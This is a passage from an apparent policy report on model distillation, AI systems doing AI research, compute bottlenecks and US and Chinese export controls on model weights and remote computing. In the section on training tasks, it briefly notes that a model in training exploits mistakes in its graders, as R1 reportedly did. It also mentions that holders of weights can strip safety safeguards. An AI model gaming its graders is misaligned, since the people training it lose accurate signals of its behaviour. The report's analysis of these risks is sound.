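The numbers in Anthropic's accusation also suggest that distillation did not replace pretraining. If the 16 million exchanges were as long on average as the examples in DeepSeek's set, they contained about 86 billion tokens. That is twenty times as much as DeepSeek used for its R1 students, but only about 0.6% of the text used to pretrain V3. Distillation could have saved the three companies a lot of RL and many experiments, but they would still have needed chips to pretrain their models and serve them to customers.

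The White House's accusation supports this reading. If Moonshot went to the trouble of obtaining GB300 chips while it was distilling Fable, it can't have regarded distillation as a full substitute for the chips.

Closed teachers matter most to the companies closest to the frontier. Moonshot and DeepSeek make some of the best open models themselves, so they can learn much across a broad range of skills only from closed models. Stopping them from distilling American models would deny them that help, but everyone else could still distil the models they publish. An institute in Russia, for example, can distil K3 without an Anthropic account. If K3 did learn from Claude, the institute's student model may pick up some of the same skills.

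## Can a published model stand in for researchers and experiments?

A laboratory that downloads a model's weights doesn't get the training code, the RL tasks and graders, or the know-how behind them. But if the model can do AI research, it can produce some of what is missing. Publishing the weights then gives the laboratory research labour as well as a finished model, and that labour can help build later models.

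### What work can a model take over?

Writing code is the clearest case in which a published model can stand in for researchers. A laboratory needs software to prepare text, divide a training run among thousands of chips and recover when one of them fails. Technical reports usually describe this software only in outline, but a coding agent can turn an outline into a working program. Agents may also supply some of the know-how that engineers usually learn on the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance fell at sessions where the company's teams helped researchers troubleshoot experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Staff attributed this to coding agents, though the evidence is anecdotal.

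Reproducing other people's results is especially useful to a laboratory that is catching up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on CORE-Bench, a test that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and has it rerun the study. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Reports on large models seldom come with full code and data, so reproducing their methods is harder.

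A model can also write training tasks, answer them and draft the tests that check the answers. DeepSeek needed more than 1,800 environments for V3.2, and a recipient of the weights could have agents build similar ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers this a plausible use of AI. Somebody still has to check the tests, because a model in training will exploit mistakes in them, as R1 did.

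Agents can also launch an experiment, watch it for errors and restart it after a crash. This saves a researcher's time but none of the chip time the experiment uses.

### Kernels for domestic chips

A kernel is a small program that tells a chip how to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A badly written kernel leaves much of the chip idle. Nvidia and its customers have spent years refining kernels for Nvidia's chips, and a Chinese laboratory that moves to Huawei's chips needs different kernels. Writing kernels suits agents because a program can time each one and compare its output with the right answer.

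Better kernels matter most to a laboratory that can't buy more chips. If agents raised a Huawei cluster from 20% of its top speed to 40%, the laboratory would gain as much computation as from doubling the cluster. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that such gains are limited, since a kernel already running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed.

Faster kernels also do nothing for the time that chips spend exchanging results. Suppose calculation takes 60% of each training step and communication takes 40%. If agents double the speed of the calculation, then:

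speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.4

Even infinitely fast kernels would make training only 2.5 times as fast, because the other parts of training would still take as long as before (Amdahl's law). Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts" for this reason, with one part of the work improving rapidly until another part becomes the limit.

Automated searches for better algorithms may gain little where engineers have already done a lot of tuning. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Software for Huawei's chips is less mature, so it probably has more room for improvement. But models have probably seen much less code for those chips, which would make them worse at writing it.

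### How much research do closed models do?

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Anthropic based the figure on internal records, including Slack messages, and used a scale that Epoch AI designed. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

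Anthropic sorted its model R&D into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The company publishes only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks Claude leads or check the ratings. Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

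A model's share of the work also doesn't measure its share of the progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

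OpenAI also used an automated classifier to judge whether agents succeeded. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. A recipient therefore needs skilled people to choose the tasks and step in when an agent goes wrong. DeepSeek has such people, but an institute with little experience of training models may not.

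### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

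Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with a $3,000 budget for model use plus credit for renting GPUs. The agents could search the web, run experiments and send drafts to AI reviewers. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but they got past every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them.

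The research itself was poor. The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with reasonable hypotheses, tested them on small datasets and dropped them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers identified many of the weaknesses that human experts later found, but the agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent.

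A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence from Anthropic of better judgement. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

Agents do much better when a program can score their work. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents outperformed people at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem in alignment research. It isn't clear how much of the progress at leading companies comes from work that a program can score and how much from open-ended research. A follower can copy much of what the leaders have found, so it probably needs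 less open-ended research than they do.

### What do open models offer?

All these systems are closed, so a recipient of published weights has to use something weaker. CAISI judged the open model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, the Claude model of February 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's R&D. This suggests that a lag of half a year can make a large difference when research skills are improving quickly. However, Anthropic's staff also learned to delegate more over those months, so GLM-5.2 might be able to lead more than 1% of a laboratory's work.

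A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues can be used to estimate the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point when spread over 16 points. The best open models were 8 points behind the best closed ones in May 2026, so researchers using them would be about half as productive as those using the closed ones (1.09^8 ≈ 2).

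This probably overstates the gap, because the fourfold figure comes from a survey and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. But they also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, which would make a lag a bigger disadvantage.

### Researchers and experiments

More research labour is of limited use if the laboratory can't test its ideas. Whitfill and Wu describe the relationship with a production function:

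research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)÷σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)÷σ))^(σ÷(σ−1))

K is the compute available for experiments, L is human and AI labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of compute caps research however much labour there is. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for missing compute, for example by designing smaller and better experiments.

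Suppose a leader and a recipient employ equally many researchers, but the recipient has a tenth of the leader's chips. The leader uses a closed model to raise its total labour to ten times its human staff. With γ at 0.5, the formula becomes simple for two values of σ:

complements (σ = 0.5): research effort = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ K + 0.5 ÷ L)

substitutes (σ = 2): research effort = (0.5 × √K + 0.5 × √L)²

The table gives the recipient's research effort as a share of the leader's, assuming the published model is as good at research as the leader's own.

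| Recipient's labour | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff only | 10% | 10% |
| Human staff and a tenth as many agents as the leader | 10.5% | 17% |
| Human staff and as many agents as the leader | 11% | 70% |

If the inputs are complements, the published model hardly helps, and even an unlimited number of agents would leave the recipient at 11%. If they are substitutes, the model can close most of the gap, but only if the recipient can run as many agents as the leader. With a tenth of the leader's chips, the recipient can probably run about a tenth as many.

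Whitfill and Wu tested which case is closer to the truth, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests they could easily replace employees with compute. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes the inputs strong substitutes.

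They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so each experiment takes more compute as the models grow. On that assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments by assumption, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's work suggests that much of what OpenAI called training was experimentation. The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in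 2020, and to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they call these findings inconclusive.

A recipient might avoid part of the bottleneck by training smaller models. If its models are a tenth the size of the leader's, it needs only a tenth of the compute to run as many experiments at close to its models' full scale. But its results would apply to smaller models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the best methods save more compute in large training runs.

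### Chips for the AI researchers

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once in August, according to Mint. By the earlier estimate for Mistral Large 4, 750 H100s could run about 29,000 agents. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to run a similar number without its supplier needing a licence, but it would have no chips left for experiments, training or customers.

OpenAI's spending suggests that research agents use more compute than that estimate implies. The company's median researcher uses over $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth use over $7,000. At $2 per chip-hour, $600 would rent about 12 H100s for a day. But list prices include a profit, and open models cost less. V4-Pro's price per token is about a ninth of GPT-5.5's. At V4-Pro's price, each researcher would need about one and a half chips, and a laboratory with 200 researchers would use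 about 290 of its 750 chips on agents.

Tadepalli builds this limit into a model of AI research. He distinguishes a model's capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, meaning how much research each chip yields on those tasks. In his formula, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, X is the amount of AI labour that the chips can supply, L is human labour, and σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another:

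research capacity = (α^(1÷σ) × X^((σ−1)÷σ) + (1−α)^(1÷σ) × L^((σ−1)÷σ))^(σ÷(σ−1))

This holds until α reaches X ÷ (L + X). Beyond that point, capacity is L + X, the total amount of labour. Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61, so tasks are complements, and the tasks that only people can do limit how much the others contribute.

Suppose the leader's chips can run the equivalent of ten AI researchers per human researcher, and the recipient's chips can run only one. The table shows the formula's results for both, where 1 is the output of the human staff alone.

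| Share of tasks the model can do | Leader | Recipient with the model | Recipient as a share of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 82% |
| 50% | 4.3 | 2.0 | 47% |
| 90% | 11 | 2.0 | 18% |

Without the published model, the recipient's output would stay at 1, so the release raises it by 70% to 100%. When models can do only a quarter of the tasks, the recipient stays close to the leader because both are short of human labour. Once models can do most of the work, chips become the limit, and a more capable model just spreads the recipient's AI labour over more tasks.

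A more efficient model would help much more. If the recipient could get the same work from a tenth of the inference compute, it could run ten AI researchers for every human researcher. A small model that does research with little compute may therefore be more useful to a laboratory with few chips than a larger model with higher scores.

### Faster progress with few chips

Research ability is arguably the most serious transfer because it changes how fast the recipient improves. By the earlier estimate, which assumes methods improve threefold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 25 months to match the leader's current model. Suppose the laboratory makes all of this progress through its own research, and the speed of progress is proportional to research effort. In the example where the laboratory has a tenth as many agents as the leader, a published model raises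 research effort by 66% if compute and labour are substitutes, which shortens the wait to about 15 months. If they are complements, effort rises by only about 5%, and the wait is still 24 months.

Better AI could also speed up AI research itself. Tadepalli asks whether this could keep research accelerating with no additional chips or researchers. New ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research effort than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if better AI adds to research capacity fast enough to outweigh this. In his model, that depends on how quickly capability and efficiency improve relative to the research effort they require, not on the number of chips. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips would therefore meet the condition whenever the leader did, though it would start from a lower level. Research kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, but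 he warns against reading this as a probability, and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues include those needs in their account of possible bottlenecks and are more doubtful. They calculate that research productivity would have to rise by at least 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, well above their rough estimate of 9%. They also consider an extreme case in which better methods work only with enough training compute:

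capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² however good the methods become. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute would then have a capability ceiling one hundredth as high.

Experience at OpenAI also suggests that chips remain scarce even where AI labour is plentiful. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the following week, compute allocated to RL work on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which took up about 85% of the freed compute. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other obstacles.

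Laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are best placed to use a published research model because they have experienced staff and enough chips to test their ideas. But they already have strong models, so their gain depends on how much better the new one is at research. At 9% per point, a model two points ahead would make their researchers about 19% more productive. An institute without a strong model would gain proportionally more, but its agents would soon run out of chips for experiments.

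## How has the law treated weights made with controlled chips?

For a few months in 2025, US export law treated the weights of an advanced model as a product of the chips that trained it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It extended the chip controls to most of the world and required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the weights control never operated. The text is still useful because the Bureau had to decide which weights embody controlled computing power.

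### Why BIS wanted to control weights

BIS reasoned that the weights are the part of a model a hostile state would find hardest to get. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and engineers can sometimes reconstruct what is missing. Weights are harder to replace because training them takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. BIS concluded that a state with neither the chips nor the weights could not use the model for threatening purposes, even if it had everything else.

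BIS had two further reasons, both about the weights file. Someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with tasks such as making a chemical weapon. A single theft could also be impossible to undo, because the thief can copy the file and send it anywhere. This reasoning is close to the second and third premises of the embodied-compute argument, but BIS applied it to stolen or privately transferred models and not to published ones.

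The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which sets out the goods, software and technology subject to export licences. The entry covered the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. At the rate Meta and DeepSeek achieved in pretraining, that many operations would take about 83 million H100-hours, or nearly 13 years on 750 H100s. BIS thought a control on smaller models would be ineffective because such models were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered them too, so it set a high threshold.

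The rule's chip controls were also based on the size of training runs. Under one programme, an approved foreign company could install up to 633 million TPP in a given country in early 2025, or about 40,000 H100s. That many chips could do 10^26 operations in about three months. The limit was to rise eightfold by 2027, and BIS set it so that these clusters would stay about a year behind the largest ones.

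Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied and partner economies could move controlled weights to most countries without a licence, as long as they stored them securely. For example, an American company could have kept its model in its own data centre in India. An Indian company would have needed a licence for the same weights, and BIS would have presumed that it should refuse.

The storage conditions were strict. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a database of AI laws and policies, requires companies to keep weights on devices that no other organisation uses. Companies also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface connected to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six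 months requires about 64 kilobytes a second. One of DeepSeek's eight-chip servers produces text at roughly that rate, so the condition would have applied to any popular service.

### Weights as the output of a plant

A US control on American weights would not have stopped a company from training a model in Malaysia on American chips. BIS dealt with this through a foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology. BIS had already used such rules for chips, so a chip made in Taiwan with American equipment can need a US licence even if it never enters the United States.

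Section 734.9(l) of the Export Administration Regulations took the same approach to weights. It covered weights "produced by a complete plant or 'major component' of a plant" outside the United States, if the plant or component was itself a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the controlled chips and servers would count as major components, so the law treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product.

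This put the embodied-compute idea into law. The weights came under US authority because of the hardware that produced them, no matter who owned the hardware or wrote the training code. A note to the section also covers foreign weights that someone has since fine-tuned or compressed by quantization, and BIS added that doing the further training on uncontrolled chips would make no difference. A company that pretrained a large enough model on Nvidia chips and then fine-tuned it on Huawei's would still have had a controlled model.

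The rule was less thorough in counting compute. BIS included all training of the model, fine-tuning as well as pretraining, but not "the collection and curation of the input training data". Much of the compute behind a modern model could therefore go uncounted. A company that had a teacher model write training examples for a student model could argue that it was only collecting data, and so exclude the compute used to run the teacher from the student's total. That total would exclude the compute used to train the teacher in any case. The 10^26 threshold also did not count experiments, which use most of a leading company's R&D compute.

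BIS treated training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures if they became available. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, traces the 10^26 figure to this judgement. The proxy's weakness was already visible when BIS issued the rule, because DeepSeek-V3, released three weeks earlier, had matched Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute.

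### Why the rule left out published weights

Publishing weights makes them available to every country at once, so publication would count as the largest export if the embodied-compute idea were applied consistently. Entry 4E091, however, excluded published models.

Part of the reason was existing law. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's summary, explains that published software and technology are not subject to the export regulations. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, "published" means available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and models such as Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek qualify automatically. That is easy to accept for DeepSeek-V4, whose MIT License lets anyone pass it on, but less obvious for models whose licences restrict who may use them. Even so, BIS plainly meant to exclude open-weight models in general.

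BIS could have changed the regulations but gave policy reasons for not doing so. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It attributed the gap partly to compute and partly to closed developers' secret methods, which got more capability from the same compute.

BIS also thought open weights had large benefits. Small research groups could study the safety of models and develop defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that needed expertise the leading developers lacked, and BIS noted that many of the best translation applications came from such companies using open weights. Governments could test the models for dangers themselves. BIS concluded that these benefits "currently outweigh the risks" and imposed no control "for now". It promised to keep monitoring open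 models, as NTIA had recommended six months earlier.

That judgement depended on facts that could change. If an open model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations or had overtaken the closed models, BIS would have lost its main reasons for thinking the risks were modest, but the legal exclusion would have remained until BIS amended it.

### A threshold tied to the best open model

The exclusion of published models also affected closed ones. If anyone can download a model, a hostile state has little reason to steal a worse one, so BIS decided not to control closed models that were less capable than the best open model. In terms of compute, the threshold worked like this:

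threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the operations needed to match the best published model

The second quantity is replacement compute, the amount needed to produce a replacement model. It therefore determined how high the threshold was, while the compute the developer had used determined whether a closed model reached it.

The rule did not make clear whose methods to use when calculating the replacement compute. Epoch AI estimated that other developers would have needed more than four times DeepSeek's compute to match DeepSeek-V2. A threshold based on typical methods would therefore have risen faster than one based on DeepSeek's. BIS planned to compare models on a range of widely used benchmarks. Exporters could ask BIS whether their model was exempt, or decide for themselves using published guidance or an opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

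The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the press release for the rule, puts the exemption more simply. Closed models weaker than the most advanced open model would be exempt from control even if they had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Grok 4's weights might have stopped needing a licence within nine months of the model's release in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about five times the threshold to train. In April 2026, CAISI, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, estimated that the open model V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, which would put it roughly level with Grok 4.

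BIS also allowed a limited amount of further training on open models. Fine-tuning counts towards a model's total training compute, so a company that adapted a very large published model and kept the result private might otherwise have needed a licence to export it. According to the rule's preamble, the limit was 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the replacement compute of the best published model if that was higher. ArentFox Schiff gives the fixed figure as 2.5 × 10^25.

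Even the lower figure is large. It is twice what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro, and at pretraining speed it would take about 17 million chip-hours, more than a hundred times what DeepSeek needed to turn V3 into R1. BIS described this as a relatively small amount of extra training, and it was small compared with 10^26. But a laboratory could have used it for a very large RL programme, and RL can greatly change what a model can do.

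### Free speech and enforcement

BIS said it excluded published weights because of existing practice and the balance of benefits and risks. Controlling publication would also have raised a free speech question. In 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case concerned encryption programs that a law professor wanted to post online. A company that needed a licence to publish its weights could make a similar claim.

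Its claim would probably be weaker. Programmers can read source code and learn ideas from it, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. A judge might see the file as closer to a machine than to a text. But researchers do study weights to find out how models work, and they need the file to check one another's results.

The government could defend controls on weights with an argument it already makes about encryption software. The export regulations, in a passage that the Diffusion Rule reprints, say that they control this software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". The court in *Junger* accepted that what a program can do is relevant to how far the government may regulate it, so the argument would have some chance of success.

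A publication control is also hard to enforce. It has to work before the file goes online, because afterwards there are too many copies to recover. BIS could threaten an American company with penalties in advance, but it would have much less leverage over a Chinese one. Without the exclusion, Section 734.9(l) could in principle have covered Chinese models trained on American chips, but it would have applied to none so far, because no released Chinese model has reached 10^26 FLOP by current estimates.

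A control on American publishers alone would not have restricted the Chinese open models, which are now the best available. It would have kept a stronger American model from Chinese laboratories only if an American company had wanted to publish one.

### How large was the gap?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that three provisions, including the one on published models, made the weights control "largely symbolic". A company could escape the control by putting its weights online. The security guidelines for approved data centres could require an operator to keep a model on dedicated devices behind guards, but they still allowed the operator to publish it, because nothing in them was to "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

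This criticism is right if the control was meant to stop capable models from spreading, but less convincing if it was meant to stop theft and private transfers. A company that publishes its best model can no longer be its only seller, so the leading American developers had strong commercial reasons to keep theirs closed rather than publish them to qualify for the exclusion. The word "intentional" in the guidelines also suggests that BIS did not mean to excuse a company whose weights leaked.

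Another gap probably mattered more in practice. BIS imposed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API, because it wanted people around the world to benefit from American models without holding the weights. Anyone with an account could still collect a closed model's answers and train a student model on them. The note on fine-tuning and quantization would not obviously cover a student model that starts from somebody else's pretrained weights. The accusations American companies made in 2026 concerned this route, which the weights control would not have blocked even if BIS had enforced it.

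### From the weights to the computing

BIS changed its policy on 13 May 2025, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS said it would formally rescind the Diffusion Rule, told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime and promised to replace it later.

The rule then stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which caused confusion about chips. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved an older licence requirement for advanced chips to a different section of the regulations. Once BIS stopped enforcing the new section, companies asked whether the old requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did, for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The weights control had no earlier version that could apply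 instead.

The government could still act on individual models. In June 2026, a letter restricted foreign access to two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter did not affect models that anyone could already download.

The remote access rule of 19 November 2026 finally removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system. WilmerHale finds it unusual that BIS's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with both ordering and writing the new rule, and takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

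BIS first had to work around its own earlier advice that selling computing capacity is not an export. The Diffusion Rule had dealt with this by controlling the weights, so renting out the chips was lawful and the export took place when the model left the country. In the rule, BIS warned American cloud companies that training a controlled model for the US subsidiary of certain foreign companies created a substantial risk of an illegal export, because the subsidiary would probably send the finished weights to its parent.

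The new rule instead prohibits using the chips, without a licence, to supply covered companies with computing power above the threshold of about 750 H100s. If the chips are already abroad, BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, which also needs a licence. A Malaysian data centre can therefore make a controlled transfer by taking on a new customer, even if it moves no servers. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days from 19 November (until mid-February 2027) to get a licence if they want to continue.

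WilmerHale doubts that BIS has legal authority for all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests it thought existing law was not enough. Congress did not pass the bill. A court might accept that BIS is regulating what people do with controlled chips, which is well within its usual role, or it might decide that the rule regulates a service and needs authorisation from Congress.

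An exception for commercial recommendation systems indicates which uses of computing concern the government. Data centres can exceed the threshold for covered companies without a licence if they provide the computing only for these systems and the exporter reports it. WilmerHale describes them as systems that rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. They are not allowed to generate anything new. Under this exception, a Chinese video company could rent several thousand H100s to decide which clips to show its users, but not to run a chatbot.

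### Does the new rule cover published models?

The November rule also covers some models that companies outside the listed countries train. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says suppliers need a licence when remote access is used "to train or supply models that are provided to D:5 entities". WilmerHale reads the rule similarly and warns suppliers to ask about their customers' customers. A data centre in Singapore could have an acceptable Korean client and still need a licence if that client were training a model for a company in Shanghai.

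These accounts leave unclear whether publishing a model counts as providing it to the Chinese companies that download it. Jones Day does not discuss open-weight models. The answer could matter a great deal to developers of open-weight models outside the United States.

One argument for a broad reading is that the rule regulates the use of chips. The weights need no licence because published technology is excluded, but that exclusion does not settle whether someone used the chips for a prohibited purpose. Jones Day also notes that the definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and any developer that publishes a strong model can be almost certain that Chinese companies will use it.

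The narrow reading seems more likely, because "provided to" more naturally describes a supplier and a particular recipient. The broad reading would also have a drastic effect, since a French or Korean laboratory that rented more than about 750 H100s to train an open model could make its data centre subject to licensing, even though it had no Chinese customers. BIS has generally left publication alone, and it would be surprising if it had reversed that practice without saying so plainly. A supplier to such a laboratory would still be wise to ask BIS.

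Even the broad reading would not cover models trained on chips inside the United States, because the licence requirement applies to hardware exported or transferred abroad. It also would not cover models trained entirely on Chinese chips.

### China's draft controls

China has also proposed to control weights, but for a different reason than the United States, whose rules try to keep capabilities from rivals. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published Announcement 48, which, according to ChinaTalk, proposed 40 additions to the country's list of controlled technologies. Chinese companies could not export 14 of these at all and would need a licence to export the other 26.

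For large models, the licence requirement would cover the weights and the core technology, including important checkpoints, source code, architecture and methods for training a model or running it more efficiently. The ministry said it had taken account of international practice, and the first of its three tests, 10^26 FLOP of training compute, matches the one in the Diffusion Rule.

The tests for size and world ranking matter more for now because no released Chinese model reaches the FLOP threshold. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Developers could avoid the size test by building slightly smaller models. The ranking test is harder to avoid because it covers any model in a global top ten for overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it handles worldwide.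 The draft does not specify whose rankings count.

This definition does not depend on which chips a model was trained on, so a model trained on smuggled Nvidia hardware would need the same licence as one trained on Huawei's. China's draft treats both weights and the methods behind them as valuable technology in their own right, so it covers much of the know-how that a recipient of the weights alone would lack.

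The draft excludes technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final. It is less clear whether a company would need a licence to publish a new model. The ministry's registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. If so, Moonshot would need permission to publish Kimi K3's successor, but anyone could pass the file on after that.

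The licence requirement was still a draft in October, with comments due by 15 November, and the final version may differ. A registration requirement applied immediately and lasts until the new list takes effect. Companies must register any export of the 40 technologies in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the list that included such a system, and thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license.

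The events that require registration include a transfer of control over the technology to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects this rule to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the purchase reversed after a security review. Under the new system, they could require a licence for such a deal even if the company had moved abroad.

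### Chip, service, weights or method?

Each of these regimes controls a different thing.

| Regime | What it controls | Main threshold | Models already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rules | Chips | Processing power and density of each chip | Not covered |
| AI Diffusion Rule's weights control | Closed weights | 10^26 operations | Excluded |
| Letter of June 2026 | Foreign access to two closed models | The named models | Not covered |
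| US remote access rule | The use of chips to provide computing | 12 million TPP | Unclear if chips are used to train or supply them |
| China's draft | Weights and methods | 10^26 FLOP, two trillion parameters or a leading rank | Excluded |

To see the differences, suppose a Chinese company rents 40,000 H100s in Malaysia for three months, trains a closed model with 10^26 operations, and copies the weights to Shanghai.

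Under the Diffusion Rule, the offence would have been copying the weights to China, because they were made with controlled hardware and sending them there needed a licence that BIS would almost certainly have refused. Under the remote access rule, the offence comes months earlier, when the data centre starts providing the computing power without a licence. Jones Day and WilmerHale describe that rule's licence requirements as applying to hardware and related items, so it offers no obvious way to stop the company from using the weights once it has them. China's draft would not prohibit either step, but the company would need a licence from Beijing if it later sold the model to a foreign buyer.

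If the company then put the weights online, the Diffusion Rule would have stopped controlling them, although the company could still have faced penalties for the earlier export. The remote access rule could also punish the use of the chips. Neither rule would require an institute in Russia that downloaded the weights to get a licence.

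## Do chip controls aim at existing models or at the capacity to train and run new ones?

Whether the Russian institute's download defeats American policy depends on the policy's goal. If the goal is to keep listed countries from having any model above a certain standard, every open release of such a model is a policy failure. The release may change very little if the goal is to limit how many models those countries can train and how widely they can use them. Officials' statements support both readings.

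### What officials said they wanted

In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design and test weapons (including nuclear ones), and monitor its citizens. BIS intended to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips or "further develop AI" for such purposes, and said it would presume against granting most licences. A downloaded model can serve some of these purposes. It could help sort intercepted messages, but it couldn't replace the supercomputer that simulates a nuclear explosion.

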